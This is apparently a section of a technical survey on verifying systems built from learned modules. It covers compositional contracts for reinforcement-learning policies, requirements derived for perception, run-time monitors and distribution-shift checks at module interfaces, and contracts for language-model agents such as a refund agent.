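Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, avoid tracking distributions by requiring success from every allowed starting state. They divide a task among several policies trained by reinforcement learning. Each policy has a set of entry states, a set of exit states and a time limit. Its specification requires it to reach an exit state within that limit, with a probability of at least p, from every entry state. One policy can follow another if its entry states include all of the other's exit states.

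The main example is a labyrinth in which a separate policy crosses each room and touching lava means failure. The whole system must reach the goal with at least 95% probability. If the route uses four policies, it is enough for each to succeed with 98.7% probability, because 0.987^4 is about 0.95. Neary and colleagues prove that the real system does at least as well as this calculation predicts. This holds even if one policy reaches some exit states much more often than others, because the next policy meets its specification from all of them.

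The method also determines which policies to train. An optimisation program sets a target success probability for each policy, and the system revises these targets when a policy can't reach its own. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), an earlier version of the work, the program at first required near-certain success only from the four policies on its planned route.

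In one experiment, Neary and colleagues reused trained policies in a new environment. Without running or training any policy there, the method correctly predicted that the combination would meet its specification. Tests of separate modules are supposed to make such predictions possible.

However, the guarantee depends on the worst entry state. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time from 99 entry states and 50% of the time from one other, its guaranteed success rate is only 50%, even if the system almost never enters through the bad state. Engineers also can't measure the lowest success probability exactly, so Neary and colleagues estimate it from trial runs. A tester needs about 230 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a policy succeeds at least 98.7% of the time from a single entry state. If the entry states form a continuous region, the tester can't try them all and has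 to assume that similar states give similar results.

For a language-model agent, the entry state includes everything in its context and the files it works on. An engineer could reduce the number of possible entry states by passing on only a short, structured record, as in the Towers of Hanoi system. But a single free-text field in that record would still allow an enormous number of them.

### When a module has no specification

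All these methods need a definition of success for each module. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry argue in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* that engineers often can't write one for perception. Nobody has a formula for identifying which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and if one existed, engineers could use it instead of a learned model.

ScenicProver avoids this problem by comparing the perception system's estimate with the true distance, which the simulator provides. The contract doesn't refer to pixels. This works for tests in simulation, but a car on the road has no access to the true distance, so it can't check whether its perception system satisfies the contract.

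Seshia and his co-authors suggest starting from the goal of the whole system, which is often easier to define, and deriving what each module has to achieve. Suppose a car needs 8 metres to stop, has to stay at least 5 metres behind a stationary car, and brakes when the estimated distance falls to 15 metres. Near that point, the estimate can be up to 2 metres too high, because the car would start braking at 13 metres and stop at 5. An estimate that is too low only causes unnecessary braking. At 80 metres, even an error of 20 metres in either direction does no harm.

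The derived requirement therefore covers only the errors that matter to the rest of the system. For some models, a program can find such requirements. *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* (Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke, 2012) presents a method that learns an intermediate assumption by repeatedly proposing a small model of a component's behaviour and correcting it with counterexamples. But the method requires each component to be a known model with finitely many states.

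Deriving a requirement also doesn't show how often a learned module meets it. In the example, engineers would still have to measure how often the distance estimate is more than 2 metres too high near the braking point, under the road conditions the car will encounter there. Many tasks for language models lack a usable requirement even for the whole system. If the goal is a helpful report, it isn't clear how many mistakes a planner can make before the report stops being helpful. A team could have another language model judge the plans, but the judge would be a learned module with its own test distribution.

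### Monitors at interfaces

An engineer who can't prove that an assumption will hold can check it while the system runs. A run-time monitor examines each input and, if the input violates the assumption, sends it to a simpler fallback or to a person. The module then receives only inputs that the monitor accepts.

A system can also check a module's output. In the braking example, a safety filter overrides the throttle controller whenever the estimated distance is too small. Vin and colleagues proved that the filter does this, so the controller needs no safety guarantee. But the filter relies on the estimated distance, so if the perception module estimates 40 metres when the true distance is 10, the filter lets the car continue.

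Monitors can check only what the system can observe. The radar's guarantee depends on the width of the car in front, so a monitor would need to measure that width, perhaps with the same camera that has no guarantee. Accepting only familiar inputs also doesn't keep their proportions constant. A monitor that accepts both easy and hard messages will keep accepting them if the share of hard messages rises from 10% to 40%.

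To detect a change in a module's inputs, engineers can compare statistics for recent inputs with those for the test set. They often check one field at a time, which can miss even a complete change in how the fields occur together. Suppose half the messages in the test set are German questions and the other half are English complaints. Later, half are German complaints and half are English questions. The shares of German messages and of complaints are still 50%, so the monitor reports no change. But none of the new combinations occurred in the test set, so the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 1. If the module errs on 1% of the old combinations and 40% of the new ones, its error rate rises from 1% to 40% without an alarm.

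Monitoring pairs of fields would catch this example, but it could still miss a change that appears only in combinations of three fields. Even monitoring every combination would miss a change in the correct answers, such as when a new refund policy makes the usual reply to a familiar complaint wrong.

### Contracts for language-model agents

Engineers can write contracts for language-model agents in the same form. For example, a refund agent might assume that it receives a customer number and a message in English, and guarantee that it returns valid JSON and never approves more than $100. A program can check most of these conditions on every call. Banu's wiring syntax is a simpler version that checks only types.

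Such conditions set formats and rules for single messages, so they can't limit a distribution. If the refund agent's contract allows both easy and hard messages, every message could be hard and still satisfy the contract. Stricter formats help only if they exclude some inputs the agent is likely to fail on.

A contract that limits the distribution has to refer to many messages at once, as the probabilistic assumptions of Li and colleagues do. Such a contract could require that at least 90% of messages be easy, and a monitor could count the hard ones in each batch of 100. An alarm set to go off at more than 20 hard messages would do so in fewer than one in 1,000 batches if the true share of hard messages were 10%, the most the contract allows, but in nearly every batch if it were 40%. QUIVER's faithfulness check also compares distributions, but it measures the gap between them instead of setting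 a limit that the upstream module has to stay within.

The monitor has to distinguish easy messages from hard ones, which may require a language model. If an upstream change alters how the messages look, the monitor's error rate may change along with the agent's.
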